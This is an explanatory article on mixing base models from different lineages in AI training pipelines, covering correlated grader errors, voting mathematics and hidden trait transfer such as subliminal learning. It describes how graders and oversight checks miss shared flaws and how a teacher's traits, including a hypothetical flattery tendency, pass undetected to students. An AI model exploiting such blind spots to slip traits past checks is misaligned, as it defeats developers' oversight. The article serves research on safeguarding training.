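# Using diverse base models as a safeguard in AI training pipelines

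## What does it mean to mix base models in a training pipeline?

AI developers now use models to build other models. One model writes training examples, another grades them, and the new model learns from the examples that pass. Mixing base models means choosing the models that write and grade from different lineages, which can mean separate pretraining runs, different network designs or different companies. This is meant to keep a flaw in one model from spreading through the rest of the pipeline. The proposal targets two harms that people often discuss together but that arise in different ways. Models can make the same mistakes and so fail to catch each other's errors, and a model can pick up unwanted dispositions from the model that taught it.

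### How one model helps to build another

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and this starting state is called the initialization. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights step by step until the network predicts the next piece of text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has a broad store of information but is not yet specialised for any particular task.

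In fine-tuning, a developer trains a base model further, on far less data than pretraining used, until it works as a chat assistant, a coding assistant or something else. Pretraining is so expensive that developers spread the cost by making many products from the same base model. Those products all keep most of what the base model learned in pretraining, including its errors.

Fine-tuning examples used to come mostly from people, but increasingly they come from other models. Training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. In hard-label distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In soft-label distillation, it learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), which carry much more information. Distillation can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report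 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

Models also serve as graders, which score or rank another model's outputs. The developer uses the scores either to throw out bad training examples or as a reward, in which case training pushes the new model towards whatever the grader scores highly.

### A pipeline with three models

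For example, a developer might want an assistant for questions about medicines. Model A writes 100,000 questions with answers. Model B checks every answer, discards those it judges wrong and scores the rest. The developer then fine-tunes model C on the answers with the highest scores. People look at samples along the way, but nobody reads all 100,000 answers.

Real pipelines contain this same chain. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, for the chat portion of the training data, NVIDIA sampled several candidate answers to each prompt from GLM-5, another developer's model, and used its own grader, Nemotron-GenRM, to select the best. NVIDIA then trained Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on the selected answers.

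Suppose that models A, B and C all descend from one base model, whose pretraining text often repeated an outdated maximum dose for a painkiller. A writes the old dose into its answers, B approves them because it learned the same dose, and C learns the error from the approved answers. This is an example of correlated failure, in which models fail on the same inputs more often than unrelated models would. If A gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and B misses a random tenth of all errors, about one wrong answer reaches C. If B misses exactly the errors that A tends to make, all ten reach C, and B may still look like a good checker when the developer tests it on errors from other sources.

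*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses software that models write, defend and attack. It proposes that whatever inclines a model to produce a certain flaw also inclines a closely related model to treat that flaw as normal and leave it unflagged. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis for all three roles together, because existing measurements cover only pairs of models.

C can also acquire a trait that appears in none of the answers, which is called hidden trait transfer. Suppose A's earlier fine-tuning left it with a tendency to flatter its users. Its answers about doses contain no flattery, and B finds nothing wrong with them, but training on them may still make C more of a flatterer. In subliminal learning, a form of hidden trait transfer, the data have no meaningful connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher a preference for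 owls, had it write only number sequences, and found that a student from the same base model came to prefer owls too after training on them. Models prompted to look for hidden traits in such data did not reliably find them.

If the developer replaces B with a model of another lineage, the new B may have learned the correct dose, in which case it rejects the bad answers. A's flattery still passes to C, because A and C still share a lineage and B checks only for wrong content, which the text carrying the flattery doesn't contain. If the developer replaces C instead, the new C should be less likely to pick up the flattery. In the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, number sequences from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5. But the original B still accepts the old, incorrect dose, and C then trains on text that states it outright,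 which a different base model doesn't protect against.

Correlated failure depends on how A and B are related, while hidden trait transfer depends on how A and C are related. A developer who worries about both has to use different base models within each pair. Even then, the developer should be somewhat suspicious of B as a teacher too, because B's choices determine which examples C sees.

Current practice combines teachers from other vendors with teachers derived from the student's own base model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists GLM-5, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the models that generated Ultra's fine-tuning data, so at that stage teacher and student come from different vendors. NVIDIA later trained more than ten specialist teachers, for tasks such as software engineering and web search, and distilled them into Ultra. Ultra generated text, and the matching teacher supplied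 its probability for every token. Several of these teachers started from Ultra's base model or from later checkpoints (saved versions) of Ultra, and a further round began from the partly distilled model.

Other developers do much the same. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model and cites similar earlier recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) defines the method as one in which the student and all its expert teachers start from the same checkpoint. One reason is probably that comparing probabilities token by token is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. But this also means that teacher and student are often most closely related at the stage where the teacher's influence is most detailed.

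### Where the proposal comes from

The idea that two differently built machines can check each other is much older than AI. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) traces it to nineteenth-century discussions of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. In the 1970s, computer scientists turned it into a method in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the versions are run side by side to compare their results. An identical backup helps when a part wears out, but it doesn't protect against a design mistake because it contains the same mistake.

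Each flight control computer on the Airbus A320 runs two differently designed programs on the same inputs, one to steer and one to monitor, and cuts off its own output if their results diverge. Four of these computers control the aircraft's pitch. They are of two types, with different processors from different manufacturers, so there are four different pitch-control programs in all.

AI researchers took up the subject because they worried about too little variety. A chapter on ethics and scale in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Creel, Card, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares a flaw in a widely used base model to a manufacturing fault in a part that goes into many cars or airplanes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds that only heavy reuse justifies the cost of such a model, so if a whole field builds on one or a few of them, their quirks could cause failures across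 the field. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says even separate models may fail alike because their training data overlap heavily and developers may train them on each other's outputs.

These early warnings were more about products in use than training pipelines, but they extend easily to training. The Australian Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the concern directly to graders. When related models agree, they may all be wrong in the same way, but to whoever is supervising them, the agreement looks like a successful check.

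All of that concerns correlated failure. The suggestion to use different base models against hidden traits is much more recent, and comes from an interview that Alex Cloud, co-author of *Subliminal Learning*, gave to the technology news site VentureBeat in 2025. Cloud suggested using "models from different families, or different base models within the same family" as one mitigation. VentureBeat also raised the idea of having a varied committee of models write the data, which Cloud thought "might be prohibitively expensive". Two base models, one for the teacher and one for the student, might be enough. Cloud limited the advice to developers who generate fine-tuning data with a version of the same model they are training, when that version has properties they would not want to pass on. Other developers may not need to change anything.

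This was a reasonable inference from the results of the time, which showed no reliable transfer between unrelated base models, but it now needs qualification. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer under every kind of difference they tested, including architecture, though they worked mostly with small models. When students learned from number sequences that the teacher had written, transfer was usually far weaker between different models than between identical ones. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, identical models had no consistent advantage.

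### How two models can differ

"A different model" can mean anything from a rerun of the same fine-tuning script to a model built by another company. The table lists these differences from weakest to strongest.

| What differs | What the two models still share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | The base model itself | Two graders from Qwen-2.5-7B, same procedure, different random seed |
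| Pretraining data order | Initialization, corpus, architecture | Pythia-160M and a variant that saw the same text in another order |
| Initialization | Corpus, architecture | Pythia-160M and a rerun from other random weights |
| Corpus | Architecture | Two OLMo-1B models with different pretraining text |
| Architecture | Often part of the corpus | Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B |
| Vendor | Much public web text, sometimes the same teachers | Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen |

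Changing the fine-tuning seed alters little besides chance events late in training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two graders that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection (zero would mean unrelated errors). Adding the grader with the second seed to a panel raised the effective number of votes (the number of independent graders that would provide as much information) by only 0.11.

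Reordering the data or redrawing the initial weights produces a new base model, but often a very similar one. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended Pythia, a set of small open models for research, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. A new initialization therefore probably does little to reduce correlated failure, since the network learns much the same things from the same text.

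Using different base models can greatly reduce the transfer of hidden traits, at least in hard-label distillation. In their number-sequence experiments, Tang and colleagues looked at the students that preferred the teacher's favourite animal more than every control student did. Among these students, the median gain in that preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 6.0 when only the data order differed, and 1.9 when only the initialization differed. The order of the table is still a rule of thumb. Among the OLMo models, the median gain was 2.1 points with a different corpus and the same initialization, compared with 3.4 with the same corpus and a different initialization.

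Models further down the table differ more but still overlap. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images, and found an average correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. Mixing families therefore lowered the correlation but left most of it in place. Ghanem's breakdown of what two models can have in common suggests why. Changing vendors changes the alignment procedure and usually the weights, but the public text that both vendors collected is largely the same.

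Using models from different families sometimes does not reduce shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used a Gemma model to audit work by Qwen models, with the expectation that they would share fewer errors, but found no reduction. The Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. This is one small study of a handful of models, but it is a reason not to assume that models from different families make independent errors.

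Names can mislead in other ways too. Cloud and colleagues saw traits pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which they suspect share a checkpoint despite their different names. Tang and colleagues found that some published PolyPythias variants, supposedly with different initializations, all had the same one, so they had to retrain their own models to run the comparison. A model's lineage also includes the models that taught it. If a developer uses Nemotron 3 Ultra to grade DeepSeek's answers, the grader comes from a different vendor and has a different architecture and a separate pretraining run, but it learned part of its mathematics from DeepSeek.

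## How much protection do several models give when their failures are correlated?

Suppose five graders check every training sample, and the developer discards any sample that at least one of them flags. Each grader misses 10% of the bad samples. If the misses are independent, meaning that one grader's miss gives no information about the others, a bad sample gets past all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Much of the appeal of using several models comes from this multiplication. But the calculation holds only if all bad samples are equally hard to catch. When they aren't, the true probability can be thousands of times higher.

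### Hard inputs make unrelated graders fail together

The mathematics comes from research on the software method described above, in which separate teams write the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled programs as random draws from all those that people might write for one specification. They defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. For graders, θ(x) is the share of possible graders that would miss bad sample x, so it measures how hard the sample is to catch.

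Take two graders, drawn separately from this population. On one particular sample, each misses with probability θ, so both miss with probability θ². Across all samples, the chance that both miss is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², which gives

P(both miss) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every sample is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the graders fail together more often than independence predicts, even though they had no contact with each other. When one grader misses a sample, the sample is more likely to be a hard one, so the other grader is more likely to miss it too.

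Suppose that 90% of bad samples are easy and 10% are hard, and that each grader misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 10%. But two graders both miss 6.8% of bad samples instead of 1%, and all five miss 3.7%, because 0.1 × 0.82⁵ is about 0.037. That is roughly 3,700 times the rate if their misses were independent.

| Number of graders | All miss, if independent | All miss, with hard samples | Majority misses, if independent | Majority misses, with hard samples |
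|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 9.6% |

Majority voting does even worse here than rejecting a sample at the first objection. Most graders miss a hard sample, so a bigger panel makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee proved that as a panel grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population fails (plus half of any inputs on which exactly half fails). In this example that share is 10%, so a very large panel is no better than one grader, and three graders do slightly better than five. If there is no input on which more than half of the population fails, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version.

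Correlated failures can remove much of the protection even when no input is very hard. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a made-up distribution in which no input defeats more than 10% of programs and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would cut failures by a factor of more than 100,000. Under this distribution, the factor was about 100, and it took 17 programs instead of five to get below one failure in a billion. They made up the distribution because hardly any data existed at the time.

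### An experiment with 27 programs

A year later, Knight and Leveson (1986) published experimental data in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted reference program.

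Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result once a computer rounds the numbers. Programmers at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

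Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programmers were students, that testing had been inadequate and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of inputs, well below the failure rates available from the critics' own experiments. They found no sign that the critics had tested independence. A later NASA experiment, analysed by a team that included one of the critics, also rejected independence, although the developers of its 20 programs had followed a process close to the one the critics recommended.

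Another objection was that a vote goes wrong only if the failing programs give the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no usable output has also failed. The objection does not apply to graders that only approve or reject, because any two graders that misjudge the same item give the same wrong verdict.

Both sides' positions are consistent with several versions being useful. In the reply's figures, groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs. Voting helped a lot, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been far lower, at roughly 0.0001% going by the published failure counts. These figures are averages, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than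 some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. Each of 23 models, running in one of five coding tools, wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. On one million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same. Using a different tool or language did not eliminate the overlap.

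Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop comes from a single bad program that failed 10,469 times; the other 47 programs average about 173 failures each. Majority voting is good at overriding one unusually bad program. It did much less to prevent failures from the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Different methods can beat independence, in principle

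Eckhardt and Lee's model has only one population, so the same inputs are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to versions that people build in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On a given input the two versions fail together with probability θ_A × θ_B, and averaging over inputs gives

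P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be negative, unlike a variance, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of the bad samples contain arithmetic errors and half contain invented references. Grader A misses 18% of the arithmetic errors and 2% of the invented references, and grader B has the opposite pattern, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, both graders miss 0.36% of the samples of either kind (0.18 × 0.02), compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. This is the best case for mixing lineages, because the two graders are weak on different kinds of error.

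There is little reason to expect a negative covariance between two methods in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. A positive covariance can still be smaller than the variance within one method, so a mixed pair can fail together less often than a matched pair even when its failures are far from independent. If matched pairs from either method fail together equally often, a mixed pair is never worse than a matched one.

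But the methods are often not equally good, and a weak grader can cancel the benefit of a different lineage. Take a grader from the earlier example, which misses 2% of easy bad samples and 82% of hard ones. If the developer pairs it with another grader from the same population, 6.8% of bad samples get past both. Pairing it with a grader that misses 70% of all bad samples, independently of the first, lets 7% through, which is slightly worse despite the lower correlation.

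Ghanem applies the same equation to a model that writes and a model that checks. Let b(x) be the chance that the writer makes a certain kind of flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If the two models act independently in each situation, the probability that the writer makes the flaw and the checker misses it is E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t). In the earlier example about medicines, the covariance accounts for the difference between one wrong answer reaching C and ten. Whether failures are independent overall depends on the pair of models and the kind of task, so the same checker can work well on one writer's output and badly on another's.

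Littlewood and Miller also asked how to divide a fixed number of versions among the available methods. If the system is safe as long as one version works, and the methods are otherwise interchangeable, the best choice is to spread the versions as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than a 3-1-1 split. They found no similarly simple rule for a majority vote among three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues note that in this case three different methods can do worse than three identical copies of one program.

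### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

A common way to summarise a panel is its effective number of votes. It depends on the correlation between two graders' errors, written φ, which reaches 1 if the graders always fail on the same samples. For two graders that each miss a share p of bad samples,

φ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example with easy and hard samples, this is (0.0676 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.64.

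If k graders vote and every pair has correlation φ, the average of their votes fluctuates by chance as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For five graders with a correlation of 0.64 it gives 5 / 3.56, or about 1.4. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it, so here even an unlimited number of graders would be worth less than 1.6 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula to estimate that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 votes.

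Because of this limit, lowering the correlation can help more than adding graders. If the correlation is 0.5, no panel can be worth more than two independent votes. At 0.25 the maximum is four, and seven graders are worth 2.8. The formula uses the average correlation and assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. Kohli therefore also used a method that doesn't need this assumption, dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix (a measure of how much of the variation they have in common), and got almost the same answer.

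The effective number of votes is useful for describing averages and similar rules such as majority votes, but it is much less informative about the chance that every grader misses a bad sample. In the worked example, 47 graders are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes, yet fewer than one bad sample in 100,000 gets past all of them, because each grader has an 18% chance of catching even a hard sample. A developer who rejects a sample when any grader objects therefore needs to know the chance that all of them miss it, rather than the effective number of votes.

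### The share of inputs on which every model fails

That number is the all-wrong rate β, the share of inputs on which every model's answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses it to put a ceiling on the accuracy of any system that chooses among its models' answers, such as a vote, a router that sends each question to one model, or a cascade that tries a cheap model before an expensive one. Any answer the system picks on those inputs is wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, would reach exactly 1 − β. Chen credits the ceiling to older work on combining classifiers by Ludmila Kuncheva.

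If all the models fail on a fraction β of problems and the best single model has accuracy a, a system that selects among their answers can add at most (1 − β) − a. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, and the best one solved 83.6%, so perfect selection could have added about 11 percentage points. Real systems gain less because they have to work out which model is right. The ceiling does not apply to a system that writes a new answer, for example by combining correct steps from several wrong solutions. But if graders can only approve or reject, and all of them approve a bad sample, no way of counting or weighting their votes will catch it.

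Chen uses a standard result from probability theory to show that β cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations when there are three or more models. This is inconvenient because pairwise correlations are easier to estimate. The table shows the share of bad samples that fall into each case for two panels of three graders.

| Who misses the sample? | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85% | 80% |
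| Exactly one grader | 0% | 15% (5% for each grader) |
| Exactly two graders | 15% (5% for each pair) | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 5% |

In both panels, each grader misses 10% of bad samples and each pair misses 5% together, so every pairwise correlation is 0.44. But the three graders in the first panel never all miss the same bad sample, while those in the second all miss 5% of them. If one objection is enough to reject a sample, the first panel therefore catches every bad sample and the second misses 5%. With a majority vote, the second panel still misses 5%, but the first misses 15%, which is worse than the 10% that any one of its members, or three copies of that member, would miss.

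A common cause can keep β high however many models the developer adds. In a simple version of this that Chen analyses, all models fail together on a share π of inputs, perhaps because every training corpus contains the same false claim. On the rest, each model fails independently with probability α. For m models,

β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

The second part shrinks quickly as m grows, but the first stays the same. If π is 5% and each model misses 10% overall, the correlation between two models is 0.47, lower than the 0.64 in the example with hard samples. Yet five models all fail on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 3.7% in that example, and adding a hundred more models would barely change this figure. So a panel with lower correlation can be less safe. Chen's mathematics problems showed a milder form of this effect. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the average pairwise correlation, and it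 predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. The actual share was more than twice that, though it rests on only 17 problems that every model failed.

A new lineage lowers β only if it succeeds on some inputs where all the others fail. A grader that had learned the current painkiller dose would do this.

### When one bad model is enough

So far, harm has required several models to fail, because a wrong answer reaches the student only if the writer makes the mistake and every grader misses it. If one objection is enough to reject a sample, adding a grader cannot let more bad samples through, even if the grader is closely related to the other models. How many more bad samples it catches depends on how strongly its failures correlate with theirs.

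Using more teachers, the models that write the training data, can increase the risk of passing on an unwanted trait. If one teacher has a trait that graders cannot see, the student may acquire it even if the other teachers don't have it. Suppose each teacher independently has a 2% chance of carrying such a trait, and one affected teacher is enough to pass it on. The risk is then 2% with one teacher and 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, with five. Knight and Leveson mention a similar effect in hardware, where redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can break.

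Correlation lowers the risk in this arrangement instead of raising it. If the five teachers always had the trait together or not at all, the risk would stay at 2%. For two teachers, the chance that at least one is bad is the sum of their separate risks minus the chance that both are bad, so more overlap between their failures means a lower total. Drawing teachers from many lineages, which helps when harm occurs only if all of them fail, therefore brings the risk here closer to its maximum.

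The calculation depends on how much affected data it takes to do harm. If the five teachers write equal shares, an affected teacher contributes a fifth of the data, and the expected share of affected data is 2% whether there is one teacher or five. Using five makes it more likely that some of the data is affected, but much less likely that all of it is. Five teachers are therefore safer than one if a trait has to dominate the data before the student picks it up, but riskier if a small amount is enough.

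The two arrangements can also occur in the same panel. If one objection is enough to discard a sample, a bad sample gets through only if every grader misses it, but any one grader can discard a good sample. Five graders that each wrongly reject 5% of good samples, independently of each other, together discard about 23% of the good samples. Requiring a majority of objections would reduce that loss to about 0.1%, but it would let many more bad samples through, especially the ones that are hard to detect.

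## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Models from different developers make somewhat different mistakes, but their errors overlap much more than they would by chance. In most measurements, using models from different developers removes only a small part of the overlap. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Errors on these tests are a proxy for the failures that matter most in a training pipeline, such as approving a flattering or dangerous answer, which have been measured much less often.

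### Models often choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest comparisons, analysed answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The one from Stanford's HELM project had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

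Every HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so random choice would produce about 13% agreement, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and two people who had never met would probably choose the same ones too. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is most relevant to a grader that works out its own answer and approves a sample if the answers match, because such a grader approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake as the model that wrote the sample.

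Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from different companies therefore agreed more often than two average models from the same company. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

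A few pairs of models made suspiciously similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain unless they have a common origin.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions, so accurate models can look alike simply because they often agree on the right answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) that removes this effect.

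The calculation starts with c_obs, the agreement between the two models. For each question, agreement is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. This chance equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over all options. c_obs is the average over all questions.

The next step is to work out how much two unrelated models would agree, c_exp. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If each question has n options, and unrelated models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong ones, then

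c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. CAPA is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models answer four-option questions with complete certainty, and each gets 70% right. Both are right on 55% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, so c_obs is 0.65. Equally accurate but unrelated models would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. CAPA is then 0.13/0.48, or about 0.27. A score of zero means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

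CAPA improves on an older measure, error consistency, which also adjusts for accuracy but treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence, so models that become more confident can look more similar. For example, two identical models that always put 60% probability on one option and are right half the time have a CAPA of only 0.20, compared with 1 if they put 100% on the same options. CAPA also does not adjust for the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, so differences in difficulty between questions can alone push the score above zero.

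Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even within individual subject categories. Other similarity measures showed similar trends, so the greater confidence of more accurate models is unlikely to fully explain the result.

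### A different family adds a fraction of a vote

Chen compared newer models within and across families, using 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One set of questions combined four tests that are mostly easy for current models. The other came from the harder MMLU-Pro. The last column of the table shows the effective number of votes in a panel of five models, calculated with Kish's formula.

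| Questions | Five models from | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier tests | One family | 0.528 | 1.6 |
| Mix of easier tests | Different families | 0.459 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | One family | 0.402 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Different families | 0.380 | 2.0 |

Replacing five related models with five from different families therefore adds the equivalent of 0.1 to 0.2 independent votes. On the easier mix, even an unlimited number of families would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes at this correlation.

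Using a different model at all makes a much larger difference. When Chen drew several answers to MMLU-Pro questions from the same model, their errors had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, five answers from one model are worth 1.2 independent votes, and one answer from each of five models is worth 1.9. In practice, combining three different models of similar quality raised accuracy by an average of only 2.7 percentage points over combining three answers from the best one.

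That comparison depends on the models being about equally good. Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, whatever their quality. On average, a majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best model on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on the easier mix, because weaker models outvoted the strong one.

### Overlap is easier to see without answer options

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because some model will usually guess the right option. If 18 models guessed blindly among four options, all of them would miss only about 0.6% of the time. Chen tested this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, every one of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. All 18 failed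 on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%).

The smaller number of models accounts for some of the increase, since 18 models are more likely to all fail on a question than 52 are. The figure also depends on the graders: it is 3.8% if one grader's approval is enough to count an answer as right, and 24.1% if all of them must approve. But tests with written answers and tests of code also had questions that every model got wrong. The 5.2% all-wrong rate mentioned earlier, on 330 problems from a mathematics test called MATH-500, has a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. On a set of 63 difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed the same five.

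In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, as Knight and Leveson had done, and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. These comparisons assume that all tests of the same kind are equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects differences in test difficulty.

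They then simulated majority votes among the programs. For each group, they compared the actual gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The table shows what share of that expected gain groups of five achieved.

| What varied | Same throughout the group | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

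Changing the model helped far more than changing the language or the prompt, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models' mistakes were independent. The 44% may understate what a carefully mixed group can do, because a group counted as mixed even if it contained only two different models, and several of the 12 models came from the same developer. The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69% in groups of five.

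Overall reliability rose only from 88% for single programs to 91% for groups of five. As in Chen's tests, the best single model was hard to outperform. GPT-OSS alone completely solved 98% of its problems, compared with 97% for groups drawn from the most reliable pair of models.

Programs can also share a mistake without failing on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and traced the causes. For one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. A low error correlation on one set of tests may therefore not hold on another.

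### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Developers might use several teachers to get more variety in training data that have no right answer, such as stories, slogans or advice. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each had its own distinct way of answering.

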